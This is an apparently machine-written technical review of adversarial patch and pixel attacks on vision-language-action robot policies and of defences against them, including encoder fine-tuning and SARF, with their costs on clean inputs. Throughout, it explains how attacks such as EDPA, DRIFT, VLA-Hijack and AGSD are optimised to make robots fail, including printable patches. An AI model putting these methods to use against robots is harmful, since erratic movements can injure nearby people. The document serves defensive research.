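# Defending vision-language-action robot policies against adversarial inputs, and what the defences cost on clean inputs

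## Robot policies, the attacks on them, and how a defence is scored

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", to robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The result serves as the robot's policy, the rule that chooses the next action from the current observation. Small, deliberate changes to the camera image can make such a policy fail almost every task. Some defences against these adversarial inputs also lower the robot's success on unaltered images.

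### From image to action

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is the policy used in most of the experiments on attacks and defences. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that the model was trained on 970,000 robot episodes. It takes a single image of 224 by 224 pixels from a third-person camera. Its visual encoder divides the image into a grid of 256 squares and turns each square into a vector. The encoder runs two pretrained networks in parallel and joins their outputs. SigLIP provides information about what things are, and DINOv2 provides finer spatial information. A small network called the projector then converts the vectors into the input format of a language model.

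A tokenizer splits the instruction into word pieces, or tokens, each with its own vector. The language model (Llama 2 in OpenVLA) processes the image and token vectors as one sequence and outputs an action.

An action here is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA outputs these numbers as text tokens. It divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and reassigns the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary to those bins. The model generates seven action tokens one after another, the arm moves a little, and the camera takes a new picture. This cycle repeats about six times a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

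Newer policies generate actions differently, which matters for attacks. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) modified OpenVLA to produce OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces the action tokens with a small extra network that predicts the numbers directly by regression. Training minimises the absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions. OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight consecutive actions in one pass (an "action chunk"), and the robot carries out all eight before the model processes another image.

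The third design is flow matching, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, brought to VLAs at the company Physical Intelligence. During training, the developers blend a demonstrated chunk of actions with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the real actions. At run time pi-0 starts from pure noise in the shape of a 50-action chunk and moves it towards a usable chunk in ten small steps:

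new chunk = current chunk + 0.1 × predicted direction

The predicted direction depends on the current chunk and on the observation, so the camera images influence all ten steps.

The policies also differ in their cameras. OpenVLA uses only the outside view. OpenVLA-OFT can also take an image from a wrist camera and readings of the arm's state, and pi-0 takes two or three images per robot plus the joint angles. In the attack experiments below, both OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0 use a wrist camera.

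### The benchmark

Nearly all the measurements come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO* (2023) explains that the benchmark was designed to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, so three of its four suites each isolate one kind of knowledge. In Spatial, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, but the location of the correct bowl varies. In Object, each task is to pick up and place a different object. In Goal, the objects and their layout stay the same while the task changes. The fourth suite, Long, contains tasks with many steps.

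Each suite has ten tasks, and researchers normally run each task 50 times, which gives 500 runs per suite. A run fails if the robot has not finished within a set number of steps. Kim and colleagues report that, with no attack or defence, OpenVLA completes 76.5% of runs across the four suites and OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1%.

### Patches and pixel perturbations

An attacker can alter the image in two ways. An adversarial patch is a small region, typically about 5% of the picture, whose pattern the attacker has optimised by computer to make the model fail. The pattern may be garish and plainly visible. Since it occupies one spot, someone can print it and stick it to a table or to the robot itself, and a single patch usually has to work in every scene and for every instruction. (The squares into which a visual encoder cuts an image are also called patches in the technical literature; in what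 follows the word always means the attacker's.)

A pixel perturbation changes every pixel by at most a small bound, epsilon. Epsilon is often set to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, which is hard for a person to notice. The attacker must be able to alter the digital image between the camera and the model, so this is the less practical threat to a robot in a room.

It can still do a good deal of damage. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports tests of OpenVLA at that bound on a different simulated benchmark, SimplerEnv. A perturbation computed in a single step changed success on three tasks by −5, +6.7 and −35 percentage points. Refining the perturbation over ten steps lowered success on all three, by 20, 20 and 45 points. On a fourth task, picking up a drinks can, the unattacked policy succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and the two attacks raised its success by 28 and 33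 points, apparently by disrupting a habitual mistake. Attack results are therefore hard to interpret on tasks where the unattacked policy rarely succeeds.

Robots are more exposed than image classifiers in that one mistake can lead to others. When a classifier mislabels a photograph, the next photograph is unaffected, but a robot's wrong movement changes what its camera shows next. With the arm slightly out of place, the new image resembles the training demonstrations a little less, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Good demonstrations offer little help because, as Black and colleagues point out, they rarely contain mistakes and so give a model few examples of recovering from one. A patch that stays in view can also push the robot in the same direction at every step, so that individually harmless deviations add up.

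The gain from action chunks fits this account. When OpenVLA predicted eight actions at a time in parallel, its success rate rose by 4 points on Object, 11 on Goal and 33 on Long, where errors have the most time to accumulate. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because errors compound less. If a defence makes the policy's actions slightly less accurate on clean inputs, those errors can also compound, and a long task may fail even without an attack.

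### How vulnerable undefended policies are

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) published the first systematic study, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They noticed that ordinary attacks on classifiers are poorly suited to robots, because pushing OpenVLA's output into a neighbouring bin counts as a misclassification but barely changes the arm's movement. They therefore designed attacks around physical movement. Their Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) drives the chosen components of the action as far as possible from the correct values. Their Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) turns the gripper away from its intended direction of travel. A third attack steers the action towards values the attacker chose in advance.

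In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO tasks without a patch and 100% with the strongest UADA patch. That patch came from an OpenVLA variant trained on the Long suite and worked just as well on the variants trained for the other three suites. Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on a physical robot arm, where it succeeded in more than 43% of 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. This rate is far lower than in simulation, but they made no adjustments for the real scene. The failures involved erratic movements that could hurt someone nearby.

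UADA and UPA need access to all of the model's parameters, and each requires knowledge of the particular model or robot arm. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which removes most of these requirements and uses only the encoders. Without using the action, it searches for a pattern that moves the image vectors far from their clean values and disrupts their alignment with the instruction vectors. On OpenVLA, EDPA produced a 100% failure rate on every suite, slightly above the 92% to 99.6% from UADA and UPA, which were built for that model. EDPA was less effective against the other two policies.

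| Suite | OpenVLA, clean → EDPA | OpenVLA-OFT, clean → EDPA | pi-0, clean → EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 100 | 1.4 → 39.7 | 3.5 → 29.8 |
| Object | 12.0 → 100 | 2.0 → 52.3 | 2.3 → 39.5 |
| Goal | 26.9 → 100 | 2.8 → 80.8 | 12.0 → 44.3 |
| Long | 48.1 → 100 | 4.9 → 86.4 | 40.8 → 70.7 |

*Failure rates in percent, from Xu and colleagues. For the two policies with a wrist camera, each camera view had its own patch.*

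Xu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The patches these attacks produce tend to look like pieces of a robot arm, which suggests that the visual encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance in its training images. OpenVLA was trained almost entirely on outside views in which the arm is always prominent. OpenVLA-OFT started with that encoder and was trained on wrist images only later, while pi-0 was trained on them from the start. But the three policies differ in many other ways, such as how they generate actions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the camera views from the effects of those differences.

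Some of the damage comes from the patch's presence in the image, whatever its pattern. In the same experiments, a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about 21 points. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, found nearly the same loss from a plain grey square at a random position. Where Wang and colleagues avoided covering the objects or the robot, the loss from random noise was only about 5 points. A defence that restores success under a patch may therefore be countering both the optimised pattern and the obstruction.

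Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that pi-0's robustness was "largely illusory" because earlier attacks had ignored the ten-step process that produces its actions. Their patch targets the first of those steps. It covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image, equivalent to a sticker two to three centimetres wide on the gripper, and made pi-0 fail 99.8% of the LIBERO tasks it could otherwise solve. The successor model, pi-0.5, did about as badly. The error compounds much as described above, but within a single decision. When Tae and Lee applied the patch at an early step alone and used clean images for the rest, the deviation shrank at first and then grew roughly threefold. Patches aimed at the last few steps had almost no effect.

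DRIFT needs the policy's weights while the attacker prepares the patch. Other work from 2026 asks how much harm an attacker can do with less:

- With the weights of a *different* policy: Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, made a patch on one OpenVLA variant that suppresses the visual features of the real arm and imitates an arm itself. It caused failure rates of 99.6% to 100% on all four OpenVLA suites and 61.6% on average across the eleven policies it had not been made on, against 37.5% for UADA. CronusVLA, a policy that takes several frames into account, largely resisted, with failure rates between 12% and 28%.
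- With nothing but the policy's predicted actions: Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made natural-looking patches that succeeded against OpenVLA in 79% to 86% of attempts on average.
- With only the public vision-language model from which the developers built the policy: Pang and colleagues still lowered success substantially on some policies, but the effect nearly vanished on others, including those with flow matching.

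Flow matching seems to help against an attacker who lacks the policy's weights, but does very little against one who has them. The second attacker is the one to plan for when a policy's weights are openly published, as they are for every model in the table.

### Two scores for a defence

A defence changes two things, how often the robot succeeds under attack and how often it succeeds when left alone. One score for each is enough to compare defences:

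Clean cost = clean success without the defence − clean success with it

Recovered share = (attacked success with the defence − attacked success without it) ÷ (clean success without the defence − attacked success without it)

Clean cost is in percentage points, and it is negative if the defence improves the policy. The recovered share is the fraction of the lost success that the defence restores.

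Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA's visual encoder further on patched images. On the Spatial suite, the original policy succeeds in 85.9% of clean runs and in none under the EDPA attack. The defended policy succeeds in 82.1% of clean runs and in 60.6% under attack. The defence therefore lowers clean success by 85.9 − 82.1 = 3.8 points, and under attack it recovers 60.6 ÷ 85.9, or 71%, of the original policy's clean success rate.

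The two scores are linked because the recovered share is measured against the original clean success. Even a defence that made this policy completely unaffected by patches would reach only 82.1 ÷ 85.9, or 96%, because it would still lower success on clean inputs. The share also becomes erratic when an attack does little harm. Random noise lowers pi-0's success on Spatial by half a point, and dividing by such a small number means that chance variation can change the share drastically.

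Whether the defence is worth losing 3.8 points on clean runs depends on how often attacks happen. If only task success counts, the defended policy in this example does better overall once more than about 6% of runs are attacked, because at that rate the 3.8 points lost on each clean run balance the 60.6 points gained on each attacked one. A robot in a locked laboratory would be attacked less often than that, so the defence would lower its overall success rate. Near people, the defence can be worthwhile at a lower attack rate, since a robot that flails under attack does more harm than one that drops a bowl. The calculation holds only for the attack that the researchers tried, and an attacker who optimises a new patch against the defended policy may reduce the 60.6-point gain.

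Both scores must be calculated from numbers measured in the same experiment. Xu and colleagues measured OpenVLA's clean success on the Object suite at 88.0%, while Pang and colleagues reported 68.8%. For pi-0 on the Long suite, Xu and colleagues reported 59.2%, while the comparison by Kim and colleagues gives 85.2%. These gaps of 19 and 26 points between papers would hide a four-point drop in clean success caused by a defence.

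Xu and colleagues attribute the loss on clean inputs to a "well-known trade-off" between robustness and ordinary performance. They may be right. OpenVLA's developers found that they had to retrain the visual encoder for robot work, probably because the pretrained version missed fine spatial detail that precise movements require. If resisting an attacker means discarding some of that detail, every robust policy will do worse on clean inputs. But the loss could equally come from too little training data or a poorly chosen training objective, in which case better methods would remove it. The measurements so far do not show whether the loss is unavoidable.

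## Adversarial fine-tuning of the visual encoder

An adversarial patch first affects the policy in the visual encoder, where it distorts the vectors passed to the language model. Xu and colleagues proposed a defence for the encoder in the October 2025 paper that introduced their EDPA attack. They use adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on attacked inputs. Only the encoder's weights change, so a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining the rest of the policy.

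### The training loop and its loss

The method uses two copies of the encoder. One copy stays frozen and supplies the target: the vectors that the original encoder produces for a clean image. The other copy learns. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of clean camera images.
2. Paste in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, and use the EDPA attack to adjust its pattern so that it does more damage.
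3. Run the learning encoder on the clean images and on the patched ones, and compare both outputs with the frozen encoder's vectors for the clean images.
4. Adjust the learning encoder's weights slightly to shrink both differences.

The patch restarts from scratch every 1,000 steps, presumably so that the encoder trains on many patterns and does not just learn to ignore one.

Write E for the learning encoder, E₀ for the frozen original, v for a clean image and v⊕δ for the same image with the patch on it. The loss is then

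loss = α₂ × ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α₂) × ‖E(v⊕δ) − E₀(v)‖²

where ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two sets of vectors. The part with the patch pulls the encoder's output for a patched image towards the original output for the clean one. The part without it is the anchoring term, which penalises the encoder for treating clean images differently from before. Alpha-2 divides the weight between them. At 1 the encoder would never change, because it already matches itself on clean images, and at 0 only patched images would count. Xu and colleagues chose 0.5.

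The two terms influence training unequally despite their equal weights. When training starts, the two copies of the encoder are identical, so the anchoring term is zero and the patched images alone determine the first update. The anchoring term affects training only after the encoder's output on clean images has drifted.

Both terms have the same target, so an encoder that could match it with or without the patch would bring both to zero. The loss itself therefore does not force a trade-off. But the patch covers 5% of the image, and if it lies over the bowl, the encoder has to produce the vectors of a bowl that is not visible. Among the limitations, Xu and colleagues note that the recorded images do not come with object positions, so some patches hide important objects, and training on those images could make the encoder worse.

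The patched-image term has a forerunner in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which trained the widely used image encoder CLIP against pixel perturbations, also with the aim of replacing the encoder in a finished vision-language model without changing the rest. Its loss had no separate anchoring term. It measured how far the worst perturbation within epsilon could move the vectors from those the original encoder produced for the clean image. Because a perturbation of zero is also within epsilon, a small worst case means the change on clean images is small too. This argument fails for patches because a patched image is never the clean image, which is a good reason to add an anchoring term.

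### What it recovers on OpenVLA

Xu and colleagues did the usual 500 runs per suite with each of three random seeds, so each figure below is based on 1,500 runs. They tested EDPA, random noise, and the two older attacks built for OpenVLA (UADA and UPA).

| Suite | Clean | Random noise | EDPA | UPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 34.8 → 19.4 | 100 → 39.4 (71%) | 99.1 → 46.6 (62%) | 98.9 → 65.4 (40%) |
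| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 100 → 58.6 (47%) | 92.1 → 43.9 (60%) | 92.5 → 58.8 (42%) |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 73.9 (36%) | 98.9 → 68.3 (43%) | 98.6 → 91.6 (10%) |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 100 → 91.2 (17%) | 99.6 → 86.7 (25%) | 99.6 → 97.4 (4%) |

*OpenVLA's failure rates in percent before and after fine-tuning, from Xu and colleagues, with the recovered share in brackets.*

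On clean inputs, failures rose by 3.8 points on Spatial, 5.3 on Object and 0.9 on Long, and fell by 4.1 on Goal. Xu and colleagues report an average increase of 1.6 points, though the figures in their table give 1.5. Without Goal, the average increase is 3.3 points. With 1,500 runs on each side of the comparison, such differences typically vary by one to two points by chance. The change on Long is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the increases on Spatial and Object are probably real. The improvement on Goal is less certain than it looks, because *VLAGuard* (2026) reports a clean failure rate of 20.8% for the undefended policy on that suite. Measured against that rate, the defence would increase failures by 2 points.

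The random-noise column shows how the defence handles obstruction alone. With the new encoder, the policy fails on average only 0.4 points more often on noise-patched images than on clean ones, down from 21 points, so the encoder has learned to cope with a partly hidden scene. The optimised pattern is still effective against it. Under EDPA, the defended policy fails 39 points more often than it does on clean inputs.

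The defence also protects against attacks not used in training. Xu and colleagues report that the average failure rate fell by 34.2 percentage points under EDPA, 36.0 under UPA and 19.1 under UADA. An encoder trained only on EDPA patches resists UPA just as well and UADA about half as well. UPA and UADA both work through the policy's actions, so it is not obvious why the results differ this much. The defence is weak against patches designed to capture the policy's attention, for which *VLAGuard* measured an average failure rate of 96.6%.

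### Why long tasks recover least

The recovered share against EDPA falls from 71% on Spatial to 17% on Long, and accumulating errors could account for most of the drop. With the patch present, the fine-tuned policy's success rate is 74% of its clean rate on Spatial, 50% on Object, 34% on Goal and 17% on Long. If a Long task amounts to two short tasks in a row and the policy must complete both, 17% overall corresponds to about 42% for each (0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.17). That is within the range of the three short suites, so the encoder may be no worse at resisting the patch in Long scenes.

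Task length does not explain the result on Goal, where tasks are short but recover only half as well as those in Spatial. The four suites fall in the same order when the undefended OpenVLA-OFT is attacked with EDPA, so they apparently differ in how much distortion they tolerate. Every Spatial task ends with a bowl on a plate, so a policy with a poor view of the scene may still do roughly the right thing. Goal has ten different tasks in the same scene, so a rough guess will often be wrong.

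This defence can still help on long tasks if the remaining distortion is small. Under random noise, the new encoder recovered 92% of the success lost on Long.

### The same defence on other policies

Xu and colleagues reported the defence only for the single-camera OpenVLA. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later ran it on the two-camera OpenVLA-OFT, updating the encoder for 50,000 steps. They based each reported figure on 500 runs and put patches in both camera views at once.

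| Suite | Clean success | Success with both cameras patched | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.2 → 96.4 | 22.2 → 96.2 | 99% |
| Long | 93.2 → 92.6 | 10.0 → 85.2 | 90% |

*OpenVLA-OFT before and after fine-tuning, in percent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The drops of 0.8 and 0.6 points in clean success are only four and three runs out of 500, which could easily be chance. The recovery is far better than on OpenVLA, but the attacks were optimised against the undefended policy and then replayed on the defended one. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the patches afresh against the defended policy, its success on Long dropped to 43.8%.

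Recovery here is still lower on Long than on Goal, but only by nine percentage points. Three features of OpenVLA-OFT might narrow the gap. It carries out eight actions per image, so a patch has fewer decisions to affect. It also receives readings of the arm's position, which a patch cannot alter, and it starts from 93% clean success on Long, compared with 52% for OpenVLA.

However, some of the improvement may not come from the policy. Zhang and colleagues also ran the defence on the original OpenVLA for the Goal suite, where it reached 60.4% success under EDPA. Xu and colleagues had reached 26.1% with the same model, suite and type of attack. This 34-point difference between two runs of the same recipe suggests that training details matter a great deal, and that the weak recovery in the original table may understate what the method can do against a fixed patch.

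A second, unpatched camera also gives the policy some protection. On Long, the undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 68.4% of runs with only the outside view patched and 48.2% with only the wrist view patched, against 10.0% with both. After fine-tuning, the three figures were 86.8%, 90.8% and 85.2%. In all these experiments, the patch for each camera was optimised separately. A real sticker would appear in both views, at sizes and angles that change as the arm moves. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot model how one physical patch looks to both cameras, and note that this may make their attack weaker than it could be.

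Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, applied the same fine-tuning method to a diffusion policy, which turns noise into actions step by step, much as pi-0 does. In simulation, fine-tuning recovered 44% of the success lost to a published adversarial patch on a task that involved moving a can into a bin, and 60% on one that involved fitting a square nut onto a peg. Success on clean inputs fell from 98.5% to 97.0% on the can task (three of 200 runs) and from 94.0% to 93.5% on the nut task (one of 200).

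Jiang also found that, after fine-tuning, the same patch moved the encoder's output only 15% as far as before on the can task and 28% as far on the nut task. The training therefore reduced the shift in the encoder's output, as its loss was designed to do, but a more strongly optimised patch cut the recovery on the can task to 7%.

Jiang's main version trained the encoder on the published patch, which was also the test patch, and reached 44% recovery on the can task. Recovery fell to 16% when Jiang instead generated a new patch against the current encoder at every training step, which is closer to the original method. The higher figure is therefore probably due in part to the encoder having already seen the test patch.

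### Training on action errors instead

Xu and colleagues' loss does not include robot actions. It penalises an error in the vectors that locate a handle as much as an equal error in the vectors for the tabletop, although only the first is likely to spoil a grasp. A defence could instead train the policy to produce the right action from a disturbed image.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial-Robust Vision-Language-Action Model for Robotic Manipulation*, did this with OpenVLA-OFT for farm robots, using simulated images of a robot arm. They altered the images with random combinations of colour shifts, lighting changes and noise. A separate module computes three statistics from each image: how unusual its colours are, how much of its content is fine-grained, and how unevenly detail is spread across it. The module adds the results to the written instruction. The model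 then predicts the action and also describes the disturbance in words, and training minimises

loss = action error + 0.5 × explanation error

The average error in the current action was 0.0826 for the ordinary model, 0.0695 for one trained on altered images, and 0.0647 with the module and explanations added. Training on altered images alone accounted for about three quarters of this improvement. For the actions that follow, the corresponding errors were 0.0788, 0.0697 and 0.0643.

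These numbers are hard to compare with those of Xu and colleagues. Although the title includes the word "adversarial", the disturbances were not optimised to make the policy fail. The model identified them almost perfectly, with 99.77% of the explanation's tokens correct, but an attacker's patch may not resemble any of the three kinds of disturbance used in training. The paper also gives no task success rates and no separate errors for clean images, so we cannot calculate how much the defence reduces performance on clean inputs or how much of the performance lost to disturbances it recovers.

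### What the anchoring weight trades

The most direct test for a trade-off within this defence would be to train with several values of alpha-2 and measure success on clean and attacked inputs for each. Xu and colleagues varied the patch size and a weighting inside the attack, but they report results only for an alpha-2 of 0.5. The closest evidence comes from work on image encoders outside robotics.

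In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP against pixel perturbations with almost the same two-part loss, and varied the weight on the anchoring term. Each gain in accuracy under attack came with a considerable drop in accuracy on clean images.

They then replaced the fixed weight with a limit on how far the encoder's vectors for a clean image may move from their original values, relative to the vectors' length. A small additional network adjusts the weight of the anchor for each image and is trained to raise it where the encoder has drifted past the limit. This gave higher accuracy under attack than the fixed weights did at similar clean accuracy.

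The method also worked on DINOv2, one of the two networks inside OpenVLA's encoder. After training at 8/255 with the loss from *Robust CLIP*, which has no separate anchor, a mid-sized DINOv2 correctly classified 69.4% of clean ImageNet photographs and 44.1% under an attack at 4/255. With the limit, it scored 80.5% and 48.5%. For a smaller DINOv2, the limit raised clean accuracy from 55.1% to 75.1% and accuracy under attack from 30.0% to 36.8%. Both scores improved, so a good part of the clean accuracy lost with the earlier method was due to how the encoder was trained. There was still a trade-off, because CLIP became more robust but less accurate on clean images as Khodabandeh and colleagues loosened the limit.

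The strength of the attack used in training has a similar effect. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA, a vision-language model, and averaged its scores on four captioning and question-answering tests. On clean images, the average was 76.2 with the original CLIP, 71.1 after training at 2/255 and 65.0 after training at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0, 20.1 and 26.3. Doubling the training strength raised the average under attack by about 6 points and lowered the average on clean images by about the same amount.

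Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, studied a task closer to robotics. Their two models, both built on DINOv2, locate a camera by finding the most similar picture in a database of known places. Before running any experiments, they decided to accept a drop in performance on clean images of at most five points. Ordinary adversarial training never produced a usable model within that limit. With an anchor to the original model and a different ranking loss, the share of correct matches under attack rose from zero to 47% for one model and 55% for the other. Ordinary adversarial training did better only when the drop on clean images was about three times as large. The anchor here applies to attacked images, as the patched-image term does in the robot defence, so the experiment provides little evidence about alpha-2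 itself.

The drop in performance on clean inputs can depend heavily on the test images. Kira and colleagues found that it reached 24 points on two benchmarks whose images differ strongly from the training data. All the clean-input results for OpenVLA come from LIBERO's own simulated scenes, so a robot with the same encoder might lose considerably more in a room it has never seen.

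## Fine-tuning that protects where the policy looks

Xu and colleagues' encoder fine-tuning protects every part of the image equally, but a robot mainly needs to see the gripper and the object it is about to handle. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed SARF, a defence that also trains the encoder to keep the policy's attention on the parts that matter.

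### Attention, and how a patch captures it

Attention is the operation with which a language model gathers information from different positions in its input. The token that is about to produce a part of the action has a query, which is a list of numbers, and each square of the image has a key and a value. The model scores every square by how well its key matches the query, and then computes

weight of a square = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all squares

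result = sum over all squares of weight × value

Several "heads" do this in parallel in every layer, each with its own weights.

Because the attention weights sum to one, increasing the weight on one square reduces the total left for the others. Suppose all 256 squares start with the same score. A patch that covers 13 of them, about 5% of the image, and raises their scores by 4 will receive 75% of the attention. The gripper, the target and the rest of the scene then share the remaining 25%.

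Zhang and colleagues call this failure attention hijacking. In their heat maps of an attacked OpenVLA, the attention of the action tokens collapses onto the patch and is still there at the end of the task. Xu and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in the attention from the instruction's words. When they put an EDPA patch in the top left corner of the image, this attention went mostly to that corner in both the first and last layers, while random noise in the same place changed it little. EDPA's objective has no term that rewards attention to the patch, so the effect also occurs with patches that weren't designed to attract attention.

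Zhang and colleagues built an attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), to provoke the failure. Its main term, weighted 0.8, rewards attention paid to the patch by the action tokens in the last three attention layers. Two smaller terms, weighted 0.5 and 0.2, have the same aims as EDPA. The attack randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and relights the patch during optimisation, which helps a printed copy work from different angles.

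AGSD and EDPA both make OpenVLA fail 100% of the time on every suite. AGSD does more damage to the other two policies. On average, OpenVLA-OFT fails 97.7% of the time under AGSD and 64.8% under EDPA, while pi-0 fails 62.6% of the time under AGSD and 46.1% under EDPA. *VLAGuard*, a companion paper from the same group, uses almost the same attack and reports that a patch covering only 2% of the image makes OpenVLA fail 70% to 80% of the time.

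Heat maps alone cannot prove that lost attention causes the failures, since a patch could also corrupt the vectors in other ways. Patches that Zhang and colleagues optimised for the attention term only also raised the failure rate, which is better evidence. A more direct test would be to block the action tokens' attention to the patch and see whether the robot recovers. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of blocking to study how policies come to rely on irrelevant visual cues, but did not study patches.

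### SARF's three losses

Like encoder fine-tuning, SARF changes only the visual encoder and takes its targets from a frozen original, but it uses two copies of the whole policy. The frozen teacher receives the clean image, and the student receives the same image with a patch on it. Each step still has to run the language model, because that is where the action tokens' attention arises, but the finished policy is as fast as the original. The loss is

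total = 0.5 × feature loss + 1.0 × attention loss + 0.3 × geometry loss

Feature anchoring compares the vectors that the two encoders produce for each square:

feature loss = 1 − average over squares of cos(student vector, teacher vector)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Zhang and colleagues call this term an anchor, but it resembles the patched-image half of the loss in encoder fine-tuning, because the student's image has a patch on it. The term can still preserve ordinary behaviour because the patch leaves about 95% of the image unaltered.

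Attention distillation compares how the action tokens distribute their attention over the image. If P is the teacher's set of weights, Q the student's, and M the average of the two, then

attention loss = average over heads and action tokens of [½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)]

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if both distribute their attention identically and log 2, about 0.69, if they attend to entirely different squares. Penalising all strong attention would be simpler, but Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *RECLAIM* that the gripper and the target also attract strong attention, so this would penalise useful attention too.

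The last loss protects the relations between squares. Let G be the cosine between the vectors of two squares, i and j, from the same encoder, and let m be the most attention that any word of the instruction pays to a square in the teacher:

geometry loss = Σ (mᵢ × mⱼ)² × (G of student − G of teacher)² ÷ Σ (mᵢ × mⱼ)²

Both sums run over all pairs of squares. If two squares each receive five times as much attention as two others, the relation between them gets 625 times the weight. Fine-tuning can therefore almost freely change how the encoder represents the background, but it must preserve the structure of the objects that the instruction mentions.

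### What SARF recovers on OpenVLA

| Suite | Clean, undefended → SARF | AGSD, undefended | AGSD, encoder fine-tuning | AGSD, SARF | Share recovered by SARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.2 → 14.4 | 100 | 90.2 | 17.0 | 97% |
| Object | 11.6 → 11.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 14.2 | 97% |
| Goal | 20.8 → 21.0 | 100 | 97.2 | 26.5 | 93% |
| Long | 46.2 → 46.6 | 100 | 99.0 | 56.8 | 80% |

*OpenVLA's failure rates in percent, from Zhang and colleagues. The recovered shares follow from those rates.*

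On average, failure on clean inputs rises from 23.2% to 23.5%, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. Failure under AGSD falls from 100% to 28.6%, while encoder fine-tuning leaves it at 96.6%. Performance again recovers least on long tasks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to small remaining disturbances of attention that add up over many steps.

SARF also defends against the older attacks, with average failure rates of 26.8% under UADA, 26.0% under UPA and 27.4% under EDPA. But its lead over encoder fine-tuning under EDPA is probably smaller than the paper suggests. Except under AGSD, the paper's figures for encoder fine-tuning match those of Xu and colleagues to the decimal, so they were probably taken from that work. In their later paper on transferring defences, Zhang and colleagues report much better results for encoder fine-tuning under EDPA. Using those results,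 SARF leads by 14 points on Goal and 18 on Long, instead of 48 and 37. SARF's lead under AGSD does not shrink, because encoder fine-tuning still succeeds in only 2.8% of runs on Goal and 1.0% on Long.

The carried-over figures also affect the comparison of performance lost on clean inputs. Encoder fine-tuning loses an average of 3.6 points, instead of 1.5, when measured against the undefended policy in the SARF paper. SARF itself loses about 0.3 points, less than either figure.

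The AGSD result is stronger evidence than a test with a fixed patch, because Zhang and colleagues optimised a new patch against the defended policy. But they kept the same objective, whose main term is designed to capture the attention that SARF trains the policy to hold in place. An attacker who knew about the defence might drop that term and optimise directly for wrong movements, as UADA does. The paper does not describe re-optimising UADA, UPA or EDPA against SARF, and Zhang and colleagues list adaptive attacks by other groups as future work.

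SARF may also have benefited from its training patches. In *VLAGuard*, the student trains on patches from the same attention attack later used to test it, whereas encoder fine-tuning trains on EDPA patches. If SARF was trained like that student, some of its lead under AGSD could come from exposure to the attack during training.

All these results are for OpenVLA, which Zhang and colleagues chose because its attention from action tokens to the image is easy to access. Applying the defence to policies that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching, such as pi-0, would first require identifying the corresponding pathway.

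### The robot trials

Zhang and colleagues also tested SARF on a PiPER, a tabletop robot arm, with a printed AGSD patch. They ran 100 trials per task and condition, varying the object and camera positions.

| Task | Clean, undefended | Patch, undefended | Patch, encoder fine-tuning | Patch, SARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79 | 32 | 51 | 74 |
| Open drawer | 71 | 23 | 42 | 63 |
| Stack | 66 | 14 | 29 | 58 |
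| Average | 72 | 23 | 40.7 | 65 |

*Success rates in percent on the physical robot, from Zhang and colleagues.*

In the robot trials, SARF recovered 86% of the lost success. Encoder fine-tuning recovered 36%, far more than the roughly 4% it recovered under AGSD in simulation. The printed patch was a weaker attack, since the undefended policy still completed 23% of its tasks. All three policies also faced the same patch, so the robot trials did not repeat the adaptive test.

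Nobody measured the defended policies' clean success on the robot, so the claim that SARF preserves clean performance rests on simulation alone. If the defended policy does at least as well without a patch as with one, the robot trials imply that its clean success is at least 65% and that the defence lowers it by at most about 7 points, give or take sampling error. A 7-point drop would still be much larger than the 0.3-point drop in simulation.

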